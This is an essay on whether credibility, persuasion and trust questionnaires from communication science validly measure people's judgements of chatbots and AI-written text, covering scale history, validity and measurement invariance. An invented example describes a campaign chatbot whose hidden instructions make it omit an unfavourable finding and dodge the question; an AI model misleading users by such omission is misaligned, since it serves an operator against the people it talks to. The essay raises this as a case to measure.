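# Can Credibility, Persuasion and Trust Measures from Communication Science Evaluate AI-Generated Content?

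## What credibility, persuasiveness and trust scales measure

Credibility, persuasiveness and trust scales are short questionnaires that record how people judge a speaker, a message or a machine. Respondents rate one or more items, usually statements or pairs of opposite adjectives, typically on five or seven points, and the researcher adds up or averages the ratings into a score. Most of the scales in use date from between the 1950s and the 2010s and were designed to assess human speakers, newspapers, health campaigns or industrial automation. Researchers now give them to people who have read AI-written text or talked with a chatbot. The meaning of those scores depends on what the scales measured in their original settings, which is less settled than their routine use suggests.

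### Credibility of the speaker and of the text

Source credibility is how believable an audience judges a communicator to be. According to *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015), Aristotle held that a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. In the early 1950s, the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues described credibility in terms of two qualities, expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is the source's ability to make valid assertions, and trustworthiness is the audience's confidence in the source's honesty.

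A crude early measure of trustworthiness predicted which sources would be more persuasive. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), Yale students read four articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. The same text appeared under different names, such as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Five days earlier, the students had rated a list of sources on a single item, from "very trustworthy" to "very untrustworthy". About 94 per cent had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1 per cent Pravda. After subtracting cases where opinions moved away from the article's position, opinions moved towards it in 23.0 per cent of cases under a trusted name and 6.6 per cent under a distrusted one. The article on the future of cinemas was an exception, as a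 movie-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The students learned about as many facts from either kind of source, and their initial scepticism towards the distrusted sources faded over the following month as they came to separate what they had read from who had written it.

The scale that James McCroskey and Jason Teven published in 1999 has eighteen items where Hovland and Weiss had one, and it restores Aristotle's good will as a dimension of its own. Goodwill here means the perceived intention of a source to serve the audience's interests. James C. McCroskey's *Source Credibility Measures* gives all the word pairs, six to a dimension:

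| Competence | Trustworthiness | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| intelligent / unintelligent | honest / dishonest | cares about me / doesn't care about me |
| trained / untrained | trustworthy / untrustworthy | has my interests at heart / doesn't have my interests at heart |
| expert / inexpert | honorable / dishonorable | not self-centered / self-centered |
| informed / uninformed | moral / immoral | concerned with me / not concerned with me |
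| competent / incompetent | ethical / unethical | sensitive / insensitive |
| bright / stupid | genuine / phony | understanding / not understanding |

Respondents circle a number from 1 to 7 between the two poles of each pair. Each dimension has six pairs, so its total ranges from 6 to 42. McCroskey warns against adding the three totals together. A competent but dishonest person could get the same sum as a kind but ignorant one. Answers within a dimension are consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers to a scale's items become more strongly correlated, is usually between .80 and .94.

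On McCroskey's form, respondents rate their own manager. Hendriks and colleagues point out that most credibility scales presuppose a known source, whereas people reading online often have little to go on except the text. They built the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory for rating strangers. Its first respondents read a science blog post by an invented researcher, whose photograph was blurred, and then rated him on pairs such as qualified/unqualified, sincere/insincere and considerate/inconsiderate. Hendriks and colleagues also wanted a new scale because, in their view, credibility scales capture whatever makes a source persuasive, while a layperson deciding which expert to depend on is trying *not* to be too easily persuaded. Their resulting dimensions (expertise, integrity and benevolence) nonetheless look much like McCroskey and Teven's.

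Message credibility is how believable an audience judges the content itself to be, regardless of who produced it. In *Measuring message credibility* (2016), Alyssa Appelman and S. Shyam Sundar developed a scale to measure it alone because, they argued, no existing scale did. Respondents rate how well the adjectives "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a piece of content. Appelman and Sundar tested the scale's reliability and validity only for news.

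Readers can judge a source and its message differently. They may trust a newspaper but reject one of its reports, or distrust a man but accept what he says because it is obviously true. In practice, though, each judgement influences the other. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* reports an experiment in which 29 participants rated the credibility of speakers in short stories. Speakers with high expertise averaged 4.65 and those with low expertise 3.30. The gap was wider between speakers whose claim fitted common knowledge, who averaged 5.02, and those whose claim contradicted it, who averaged 2.93. The participants were judging the speakers partly by their claims. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer without a named author has even less other information to go on, so a source credibility score given after reading probably reflects, in large part, a judgement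 of the text.

### Perceived message effectiveness

People who run health campaigns have to choose among draft messages before they pay to broadcast any of them. They can do this cheaply by showing the drafts to members of the target audience and asking how persuasive each one is. These ratings are called perceived message effectiveness (PME).

Some PME items are about the message, such as "This ad was convincing." Others are about the respondent's reaction to it, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke" or "This message makes me concerned about the health effects of smoking." A committed smoker could agree with the first statement and disagree with the other two. Some PME questionnaires also include an item on how believable the message was. Message credibility scales measure this too, so the two scores will be correlated partly because of the shared content.

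None of these items measures actual message effectiveness, which is the change in attitude, intention or behaviour that a message causes, measured against a comparison group. How well PME predicts that change is disputed. Researchers had doubts about the concept well before anyone applied it to machine-written text. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a study of 155 students and 100 other adults, criticises researchers for gathering such ratings "without much knowledge of the conceptual meaning or empirical properties" of them. Its respondents seemed to make two judgements, one of the message's overall impact and one of its particular attributes, although a single broader factor might account for both.

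### Trust in machines, and reliance on them

The third family comes from engineering psychology, where researchers worried about pilots and plant operators who relied on automation too much or refused to use it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as following the advice or leaving the machine switched on. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

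Circumstances often keep people from relying on automation they trust. An operator may have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", so a trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did.

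Lee and See also distinguish the amount of trust from its calibration, which is the match between how far people trust or rely on a system and how reliable the system is. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system too much, and it took them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers may have trusted them too little. Overreliance means accepting a source's answer when it is wrong. Whether a high trust score is good or bad therefore depends on how well the system performs.

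The most popular questionnaire in this family is the 12-item scale by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, published first in a report for the US Air Force and then in a 2000 journal article. Respondents rate statements such as "I am wary of the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust: that the system is deceptive, is underhanded and will do harm, and that the respondent is wary of it and suspicious of what it intends, does or produces. The other seven are that the system provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable, and that the respondent is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it.

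Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed these statements from people's judgments of words. They started with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English removed some words and suggested others. Next, 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or to distrust, some thinking of people, some of automation and some of trust in general. Ratings for trust and distrust had a correlation of about −.95, so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. Other researchers have since tested that conclusion with AI systems. Finally, 30 people, ten for each kind of trust, compared 30 of the words and judged how similar the two words in each of the 435 possible pairs were. A cluster analysis grouped the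 words that people found alike, and Jian and colleagues turned the groups for automation into statements. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that also contained *honesty*, *friendship* and *love*.

Nobody rated an actual machine at any stage. Jian and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the scale "proposed" and describing the experiment that would validate it. The experiment would make a system's performance worse and test whether people both relied on it less and rated it lower. They also found that much the same words ranked highest for trust in people and trust in automation, and inferred that results about trust between people might carry over to machines. This gives some support for using one vocabulary for both, but the participants were university members in the mid-1990s, who were very unlikely to have conversational software in mind.

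Later work found weaknesses in this popular scale. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of human–robot interaction questionnaires, found that the journal version met 6 of 13 guidelines for scale development. The journal version does not define trust or test the scale's reliability or validity, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tried out the finished statements, as opposed to the single words. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, found evidence that the original form skews towards positive ratings. If so, an average somewhat above the midpoint of 4 is weak evidence that people trust the system.

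Trust questionnaires differ slightly in what they measure. Körber's 19-item scale (2019), reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes both "The developers are trustworthy" and "The system works reliably." Someone who finds a chatbot useful but dislikes the company that runs it would score lower on Körber's scale than on Jian's.

### Seventy years without an agreed definition

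A systematic count suggests that such problems with single scales are common, at least for credibility. In *Believing in Credibility Measures*, Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023) reviewed quantitative research on mediated communication from 1951 to 2018 and found 259 credibility scales in 181 articles. Only 79 of the articles defined the concept they measured, and just 34 of the definitions referred to the specific object under study, such as a website or a news story. The scales contained 198 different items, 123 of which occurred only once or twice. The most common was "trustworthy", but the items also included "sexy" and "sociable", whose connection with credibility is hard to see.

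Researchers usually distinguish the credibility of sources, of messages and of media such as television or the web. Hanimann and colleagues ran a cluster analysis of the scales' items and found that the scales did not group this way. The largest cluster contained 75 scales for sources, 43 for messages and 38 for media, all using much the same adjectives. They propose dropping media credibility as a separate concept and keeping source and message credibility apart, provided that researchers make clear to respondents which of the two they are rating.

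The scales look much better on reliability. Of the 192 with a reported reliability figure, 189 had an alpha above .70, and the average was .87. But alpha shows only that answers to the items correlate, and answers to a few near-synonyms will correlate whatever they measure. Evidence on validity was scarce. Among 183 new or adapted scales, researchers had run a validity test such as a factor analysis on 28.4 per cent and a pretest on 8.2 per cent. About half of the articles relied on student samples, and most used data from the United States.

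This variety may be justified, because credibility is a judgement about a particular thing in a particular situation. Hanimann and colleagues agree that a scale for a news anchor should perhaps differ from a scale for a website. They object that without a definition of credibility, nobody can tell whether a researcher adapted a scale deliberately or put it together carelessly. The same doubt applies to any credibility scale in which a researcher has replaced "the speaker" with "the chatbot". The review by Hanimann and colleagues doesn't cover that substitution directly, because it excluded articles on the credibility of technologies.

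### Four things "valid" can mean

People who dispute whether these scales are valid for AI-generated content tend to conflate several claims that need different evidence, so it helps to separate and name four questions.

- The concept question: do the items measure the concept that the scale is named after? Methodologists call this construct validity.
- The comparison question: do the items measure the concept in the same way for human and AI sources? This is measurement invariance, and without it a difference between two average scores is hard to interpret.
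- The prediction question: do scores predict what people then believe or do?
- The accuracy question: do scores track whether the content is true?

A trust rating can predict persuasion without measuring accuracy. In Hovland and Weiss's study, the sources that students had rated trustworthy on a single item changed more opinions. But those ratings could not be a measure of the articles' accuracy, because Hovland and Weiss had written two versions of every article, one for each side, and put the same trusted name under both. Some students read under Oppenheimer's name that an atomic submarine was practicable, and others read that it was not, so at most one version reached the right conclusion. The validation that Jian and colleagues proposed would address both prediction and accuracy, because the experimenter controls how good the system is and observes reliance and ratings together.

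An invented example shows how the questions separate for a chatbot. A hiker asks how long to boil pasta in a hut at 3,000 metres and gets this reply:

> Good thing to check before you go! Because the air is thinner at that height, water boils at a higher temperature than at sea level, around 110 °C. Your pasta will cook faster, so you can take about two minutes off the packet time and taste it early.

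The reply is fluent and friendly, but it has the facts backwards. Water boils at roughly 90 °C at that altitude, so pasta takes longer to cook. Suppose that 200 hikers read the reply and rate it on Appelman and Sundar's three adjectives, giving it an average of 6.2 out of 7. Suppose also that interviews confirm they gave high marks because they believed the reply, which is evidence that the scale measures the concept it is meant to measure. If the hikers who gave the highest marks are also the most likely to take the pot off early in the hut, the scale predicts behaviour as well.

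Now suppose 200 other hikers read a corrected reply in the same cheerful tone, and their average is also 6.2. The scale has failed to distinguish the correct reply from the wrong one. Finding this out required scores for both replies, because a score for a single answer can't show whether ratings depend on accuracy. The same three adjectives might work with other raters. A group of physics teachers, for example, might give the wrong reply a 2 and the right one a 6. Whether credibility ratings track accuracy depends on what the raters already know, and people mostly ask a chatbot questions when they don't know the answer.

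Suppose a third group reads the wrong reply attributed to a mountain guide and rates it 6.6. The extra 0.4 could mean that people believe guides more than chatbots. It could also mean that the word "authentic" fits a guide's advice more easily than a program's output, in which case they may believe both equally. Only a test of the comparison question can distinguish these explanations, so a larger sample of hikers would not help.

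People's trust in a chatbot doesn't always match their reliance on it. Suppose a chatbot gives two hikers the wrong cooking time for pasta. One rates it low on every item of the Jian trust scale but follows its advice because she has four friends to feed and no signal to look anything up. The other gives it top ratings but boils his pasta for twenty minutes because he likes it soft. A researcher using only the questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the second hiker was exposed to the error and the first was not.

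## What the scales assume about a human source

To rate a chatbot on McCroskey and Teven's scale, a researcher only has to replace "your manager" with "the chatbot" in James C. McCroskey's instructions. The word pairs can stay the same. But each pair makes sense for a manager because of something that is true of managers and may not be true of a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. Respondents will circle a number anyway, and it is hard to work out what that number measures.

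### Goodwill items and intentions

The items "cares about me" and "has my interests at heart" are about intentions. An employee may misjudge whether her manager wants her to do well, but the question has an answer. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has intentions, and few respondents will settle the matter before answering. They are more likely to rate something easier to judge, such as the tone of the reply, how well it fitted their circumstances, or the company's reasons for offering the chatbot free. Tone probably matters a good deal. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a paper on courtesy and morality in conversations with AI, notes that people judge polite systems more trustworthy, although it holds that these conversations lack the social relationship that gives politeness its function between people.

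The goodwill scale has no option for a respondent who thinks "cares about me" doesn't apply to software. McCroskey's instructions define 4 as "undecided", so she will probably circle 4 on all six items, for a total of 24, the midpoint of the 6-to-42 range. An employee who has known a manager for years and considers his goodwill average would give him the same total.

The belief that a chatbot is only a program can also lead people to give opposite ratings to items on the same scale. Someone who holds this belief firmly might give the lowest rating for "cares about me", because programs don't care, and the highest for "not self-centered", because a program has no self to put first. This combination would be puzzling for a manager, but for a chatbot both ratings follow from the same belief. Their average is again the midpoint.

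Some researchers have reworded the items. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item trust scale on which respondents judge, for example, whether an AI "likely cares about our well-being". "Likely" lets people agree without claiming to know, and "our" refers to everybody's interests rather than one person's. The scale's original developers started from a theory that separates benevolence from integrity, but the two merged in their factor analysis, which groups items by how closely people's answers move together. They named the combined factor human-like trust, and competence remained a separate factor. People may have a general impression of how much an AI resembles a decent person, and report it whether the item is about caring or honesty. Or the items may be worded too similarly. In the 2026 data, answers to the well-being item and to one about being "sincerely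 concerned" with users' problems overlapped so much that the researchers had to adjust their statistical model.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 270 American Reddit users to rate the ability, integrity and benevolence of an AI assistant built into a Reddit page. Participants who found the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three. After the analysis controlled for perceived intelligence, those who saw the assistant as more like a person also rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more able or more principled. These are correlations between answers that people gave in one sitting, and a link that is significant for one dimension but not for another doesn't prove that the two links differ. Still, the pattern fits the suspicion that a machine's goodwill score partly measures how much it seems like a person.

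### Honesty, when nobody knows what the speaker believes

We judge someone's honesty by comparing what she says with what she believes. A doctor who reads out a wrong dose from an outdated handbook is mistaken but honest, unless she knows the dose is wrong. People reading a chatbot's answer have no comparable idea of what the model believed, if it believed anything, so they can easily end up answering an honesty item by judging whether the answer was right.

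For *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 American students between April and June 2023 about how they judged the information ChatGPT gave them. One student complained that it cited websites and people that didn't exist, such as a "Mr. Johnson". A rater with that experience might well circle "dishonest" on a credibility scale, which would record a factual error as a character flaw.

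Another student trusted ChatGPT for serious work because it seemed to give "a nonbiased answer", whereas Google turned up other people's opinions. This resembles the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines have typical traits such as objectivity or precision. Researchers have built a separate scale to measure it. Neutrality is different from honesty, since a partisan can say what she really thinks and a liar can sound neutral. "Moral" and "ethical" are even more open to interpretation. One respondent may think of the chatbot's refusal to help with something harmful, and another of the company's treatment of the authors whose books it used.

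### Competence that carries over

Calling a person an "expert" is useful because people's skills come in familiar combinations. A pharmacist who explains one drug interaction correctly probably understands the next one too, because her training covered both and she was examined on it. Customers know roughly what pharmacists learn, so they can treat one good answer as evidence of that wider knowledge.

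A model's strengths and weaknesses don't follow the familiar pattern of a human expert's. Some of the students whom Choi and colleagues interviewed relied on ChatGPT for grammar or code, while others had caught it getting calculus wrong. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but readers can still learn little from a single reply about which related questions the model would get wrong. Students also used the version number as a clue to credibility, which was sensible because "ChatGPT" refers to a whole series of models. A competence score for "ChatGPT" may therefore describe a model that is no longer available.

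The pair "trained / untrained" is ambiguous when the source is a language model, because engineers also use "training" to mean adjusting a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of text. Every language model has been trained in this sense, so a respondent who knows this may circle 7 for "trained" whatever she thinks of the model's answers.

People also don't always infer general ability from a range of skills. Mao and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see an assistant that only summarised the post or one that also added topic tags and fact-checking. Participants who saw all three functions thought the assistant could do more things, but they didn't reliably think it was more intelligent.

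### Whose voice is "authentic"?

Appelman and Sundar's message credibility scale avoids many of these problems, because "accurate" and "believable" describe a text rather than a speaker. "Authentic" is the exception because it implies an author. A letter is authentic if its supposed author really wrote it, and an account is authentic if its author speaks in her own voice. Someone rating a chatbot's reply on this word may fall back on how natural it sounds. One student in the interviews liked answers when "it doesn't feel like it's a computer-generated response". On that reading, the most authentic chatbot is the one most easily mistaken for a person, which is close to the opposite of the word's usual meaning.

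The scales are even harder to apply to text that a person and a model produced together. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) measured trust with statements such as "The author seems honest and genuine" and "The author thought about the impact on readers when writing this post." One of the students interviewed in 2023 used ChatGPT to revise his LinkedIn posts. He wrote a paragraph, asked the model to clean it up, and asked for something simpler when the result sounded like Shakespeare. The model chose many of the words he used to make his point. A reader who agrees that "the author" thought about readers could mean the student when he drafted the post, the student when he rejected the fancy version, or the model. The LinkedIn researchers also included a statement that doesn't mention an author, "I perceive this post as trustworthy", to check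 whether the author items matched people's overall judgement. A close match would suggest that the answers were consistent, but it wouldn't show whom respondents had in mind.

### Who is the source?

Even a respondent with clear views on intentions and honesty has to decide whose intentions and honesty to rate. In *Human-What Interaction?*, Solomon and Wash (2014) pointed out that anyone using an internet-connected device deals with many sources at once, including the hardware, the company, its engineers, other users and advertisers. They argued that people can't attend to all of these together and orient themselves to a few at a time. A chatbot's answer has at least four possible sources: the model, the company that built it, the web pages the answer cites, and the operator, which is the organisation that set up the chatbot for its own purposes and wrote its standing instructions, which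 users normally don't see.

Early experiments suggested that people think of the machine itself as the source. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) reports two studies in which every participant had the same interaction with a computer. The researchers told some participants that they were dealing with the computer, and others that they were dealing with a person behind it, a programmer in the first study and someone elsewhere on the network in the second. The two groups responded differently, so those who believed they were dealing with a computer can't have been picturing a programmer.

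Users disagree about whether a chatbot and the company behind it are the same source. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 Americans go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, then draw where their information went. For Gemini, four people drew the chatbot and Google as one entity, and four drew the chatbot as an interface through which Google did the work. These eight applied their trust in Google, or their distrust of it, to Gemini. One, for example, wouldn't give Gemini his payment details because of Google's privacy record. Another four saw Gemini as the main actor and did not extend their trust in Google to it. The other nine left Google out and drew the chatbot dealing directly with the booking service. All 21 drew ChatGPT that way, leaving out its maker, OpenAI. Participants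 were judging whether to trust the chatbots with personal data, not whether the answers were true, and 21 interviews can't give reliable proportions. But the interviews do show that when users call Gemini trustworthy, some are judging Google and others aren't.

Cited pages further complicate the question of who the source is. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) studied ways to show users how reliable a chatbot's answers are. Its participants said they judged an answer by its sources, such as news organisations, government websites and research papers. Several had also come across dead or made-up links. A made-up citation can lead readers to trust a claim because of the reputation of an agency that never published it.

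An invented case shows what all this does to a score. A campaign is asking a county's voters to approve a tax on sugary drinks, and it runs a chatbot built on a large company's model. A voter called Maya asks whether the tax would do any good, and gets this reply:

> Great question! The state health department says that adults who have one or two sugary drinks a day are more likely to develop type 2 diabetes than adults who rarely have them. Measure 12 would make those drinks more expensive. Want me to find your polling place?

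The quotation is accurate. The campaign's instructions, which Maya can't see, also tell the chatbot never to mention another of the department's findings, that shoppers near a county line tend to drive across it to avoid such taxes. Suppose Maya fills in McCroskey's form four times, with a different source in mind each time.

| Source Maya has in mind | Competence | Trustworthiness | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
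| The language model | 33 | 24 | 24 |
| The company that built the model | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| The campaign that wrote the instructions | 21 | 14 | 12 |
| The health department | 39 | 37 | 36 |

She is undecided about the model's motives, thinks the company wants her subscription, knows the campaign wants her vote and believes the department wants her to stay healthy. None of her answers in the four rows is wrong. If the form names only "the chatbot", she could give any of them.

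Suppose that 100 voters share Maya's opinions. If half of them think of the department as they fill in the form and half think of the campaign, their average for goodwill is 24. It would also be 24 if all of them thought of the model and were undecided about it. If the campaign then puts the department's logo beside each reply, and 80 of the 100 now think of the department, the average rises to 31.2, even though no voter's opinion of the department, the campaign or the model has changed. A researcher could easily report that the logo made the chatbot seem more caring.

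The obvious fix is to name the source in the item, as in "The organisation that set up this chatbot has my interests at heart." This works for Maya, who knows that there is a campaign, but many users don't know that a chatbot has an operator or haven't thought about it. If Solomon and Wash are right that people attend to only a few sources at a time, a form that names all four will collect some opinions that respondents didn't have while they were reading. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) raises the related problem that ordinary social media users and agents of a foreign state can both use a model to write messages. The intent behind the messages would differ even though the model was the same.

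### Signals that used to cost something

Readers who know nothing about a source judge it by the text, and this works fairly well for human authors. Giving exact dates, technical terms and references takes knowledge or research, and someone who doesn't know the subject tends to be vague or give up. People also have a reason not to sound surer than they are, because a colleague who is often sure and often wrong loses others' respect. A language model produces polished, detailed text about as easily when its answer is wrong as when it is right.

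How much a feature of the text should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often it appears in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose that on a question-and-answer forum, 80 per cent of correct answers include a precise reference and only 20 per cent of wrong ones do. If a reader thinks an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, seeing a precise reference should raise their estimate that it is right from 50 to 80 per cent. If an AI model instead includes a precise reference in 95 per cent of its correct answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones, the same reader's estimate should rise only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

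The model can still be reliable. If nine in ten of its answers are correct, a reader can reasonably expect a correct one, and the reference gives little further reason to expect it. But a competence score based on the reference would be about as high for the incorrect answer as for the nine correct ones.

The students interviewed in 2023 used cues of this kind. One said that poor grammar or punctuation would have changed their view of ChatGPT's credibility. ChatGPT's grammar is rarely poor, so nearly all its answers pass that test. Others valued a natural, human-like tone. Courtesy reveals less about a chatbot, which is equally polite at any hour, than about a tired shop assistant, who has to make an effort.

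Some signals remain useful because the reader can check them. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* liked seeing excerpts from the source next to the answer, which made the answer easier to verify and invented material easier to spot. Although excerpts are easy to produce, a reader who checks can easily expose an invented one. Students told Choi and colleagues that they often didn't check when they were short of time or the task was trivial.

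### Do people treat computers as social actors?

A good reply to much of this is that these scales measure perception. McCroskey and Teven's goodwill, for example, is *perceived* goodwill. Television viewers can sensibly rate a fictional doctor as caring. Likewise, if people feel that a chatbot cares about them, the scale can measure that perception regardless of what the chatbot feels.

A research tradition known as "computers are social actors" supports this reply. In experiments during the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues found that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it. According to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people were polite to polite computers, applied gender stereotypes to computers with gender cues, and favoured a computer on their own team. They did so even while denying that computers deserved social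 treatment.

That last finding shows that the social response is robust, but the participants' denial is their explicit opinion, which is what a questionnaire collects. Someone can thank a chatbot warmly and then circle "doesn't care about me". Politeness towards machines is therefore weak evidence of how people will answer a questionnaire. The evidence is also old and comes from much simpler computers. Mao and colleagues mention a recent repetition of one of the experiments, with ordinary desktop computers, that found narrower effects and suggested that novelty had contributed to the original results. Conversational software gives people far more to respond to than a 1990s desktop did, but it is also becoming familiar.

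If people judged machines exactly as they judge each other, a machine and a person who did the same job equally well would get the same scores. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) tested this by combining 146 studies in which people dealt with a partner they believed to be either a human or an artificial agent, such as a robot or a chatbot. The partner's performance was the same in both cases. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means the agent scored lower.

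| Response to the partner | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Agency (capacity to act intentionally) | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Responsibility for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Trust, as people reported it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust, as people's behaviour showed it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

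People do form impressions of machines, so the scales have something to measure, but these impressions differ from the ones people form of humans. Agents scored almost half a standard deviation lower than humans on competence for the same performance, so a competence score doesn't reflect performance alone. The gap was smaller for agents that existed only on a screen (−0.23) than for physical robots (−0.67), and a text chatbot is closer to the on-screen agents.

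Goodwill wasn't among the main categories. The closest was customer orientation, the partner's perceived commitment to meeting one's needs, on which agents scored 0.87 lower than humans. Only three studies measured it, so the figure is tentative. Agents did not differ significantly from humans on perceived empathy and rapport. People in these studies apparently granted machines a sympathetic manner more readily than a commitment to their interests, which is roughly the difference between tone and intention in the goodwill items. Across all such relational ratings, agents scored 0.71 lower than humans when participants only imagined the encounter, but no lower when they had a live one.

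People trusted agents about as much as humans while rating them less competent and less likeable, which is odd because most theories hold that trust comes from perceived competence and goodwill. The mismatch may arise partly because the table's rows come from different studies. The evidence of equal trust is also stronger for behaviour than for questionnaires. The behavioural data were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, while the ratio for questionnaires was under 3. "Trustworthy" may also mean something different to people rating a machine, in which case equal averages don't show equal trust. Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule this out because the questionnaires varied too much in format and quality to compare. None of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria, so the table describes robots, scripted programs and machines with a hidden human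 operator. It is a baseline for chatbots like ChatGPT but can't replace data on them.

Choi and colleagues interviewed students, who described in their own words what made an answer from ChatGPT credible. The researchers sorted the replies into nine criteria. Six belonged under expertise, such as correctness, relevance and being up to date. The other three belonged under trustworthiness: freedom from bias, explaining the reasoning, and sounding human. None of the nine was about whether ChatGPT or its maker meant well by the student. Choi and colleagues concluded that students didn't seem to know enough to judge whether language models or their developers have good intentions.

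This is suggestive, but less than it might seem. The interviewers asked about the quality of information, which steers people towards the text, and the researchers had adopted a two-part model of credibility with no separate place for goodwill. Seventeen of the 25 students were studying information science, and most had used an early version of ChatGPT. Even so, the interviews expose a weakness in the perception argument, which depends on people forming a perception of goodwill. These students mostly didn't bring it up. If a respondent has never wondered whether ChatGPT cares about her until she has to rate it on a form, her rating reflects a real opinion, but one that the form produced.

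### Attributing goodwill and having it

A questionnaire can support the claim that people attribute goodwill to a chatbot, but not the claim that the chatbot serves their interests. Studies of human sources seldom had to dwell on this difference because people often know the source well. Employees rating a manager, for example, can check their impression against months of meetings and pay reviews, while a chatbot user may have had only one pleasant conversation.

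Researchers can test the second claim without settling whether a model has intentions. They can look for cases where the user's interests conflict with those of the company or the operator, and check whose interests the answers favour. In Maya's county, that means reading the campaign's instructions, or asking the chatbot whether shoppers will just drive to the next county for their drinks. Suppose it changes the subject every time. A neighbour of Maya's who found the chatbot charming, and gave it 40 out of 42 for goodwill, has reported his impression accurately. His rating may even predict how he votes, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot served his interests.

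## Tests of whether the questionnaires work when the source is an AI

Researchers can check whether "cares about me" means the same thing for a chatbot as for a manager by studying how answers to that item relate to answers to other items. Suppose employees distinguish a manager's kindness from his honesty, but users give a chatbot much the same mark for both. The manager's goodwill score would then add information that his honesty score lacks, while the chatbot's would add almost none. Researchers often skip this kind of check. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI reword the questionnaires they borrow, for example by changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence", and add that few test the new version.

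### Factor analysis

Factor analysis groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. For example, 300 people might rate how expert, trained, caring and understanding a speaker is. Suppose people who give a high mark for "expert" usually give one for "trained", and the same is true of "caring" and "understanding", but a person's mark for "expert" doesn't predict their mark for "caring" well. Two underlying judgements, or factors, would then explain the four answers. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, usually between 0 (no link) and 1 (a perfect link).

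In an exploratory analysis, the researcher derives the grouping of items from the answers. In a confirmatory analysis, she specifies the grouping in advance and checks how well it reproduces the correlations between items, preferably with new respondents. The CFI measures fit by comparing her model with one in which the items are unrelated, and a value near 1 is good. The RMSEA and the SRMR measure the remaining discrepancy between the model and the data, so low values are good. The RMSEA also adjusts for the model's complexity. Scharowski and colleagues looked for a CFI of at least .95, an RMSEA below .06 and an SRMR of .08 or less, though other researchers accept looser limits.

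Researchers, not the software, name the factors after reading the items that were grouped together, so a factor called "goodwill" measures only what its items measure. The grouping also depends on which items the questionnaire includes, so a questionnaire with no items about benevolence can't produce a benevolence factor.

### Comparing a person's score with an AI's

Two sources can produce the same grouping of items and still not have comparable scores. The usual model of an answer is:

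> item score = intercept + loading × underlying credibility + error

The intercept is the score an item gets when underlying credibility is zero, a point the researcher can set at any level. The loading is the number of points the item rises for each extra unit of credibility. The error term covers whatever else affects one person's answer to that item, such as misreading it. Measurement invariance means that the intercepts and loadings are the same for a human and an AI, so two equally credible sources will get the same average score.

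An invented example shows what happens when the intercepts differ between sources. A doctor and an AI each answer a health question, and readers find the two answers equally believable. They rate both sources on McCroskey and Teven's eighteen pairs, and the researcher averages all eighteen, which McCroskey advises against. Suppose underlying credibility is zero for both sources. For the doctor, every intercept is 5, so the average is 5.0. For the AI, the twelve competence and trustworthiness items also have intercepts of 5, but the six goodwill items have intercepts of 3.8 because readers think software can't care about anybody. The AI's average is (12 × 5 + 6 × 3.8) / 18 = 4.6, so the researcher reports a credibility gap of 0.4.

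The same drop could hide a real difference. If readers found the AI's answer *more* believable by 0.4 and every loading were 1, both sources would average 5.0.

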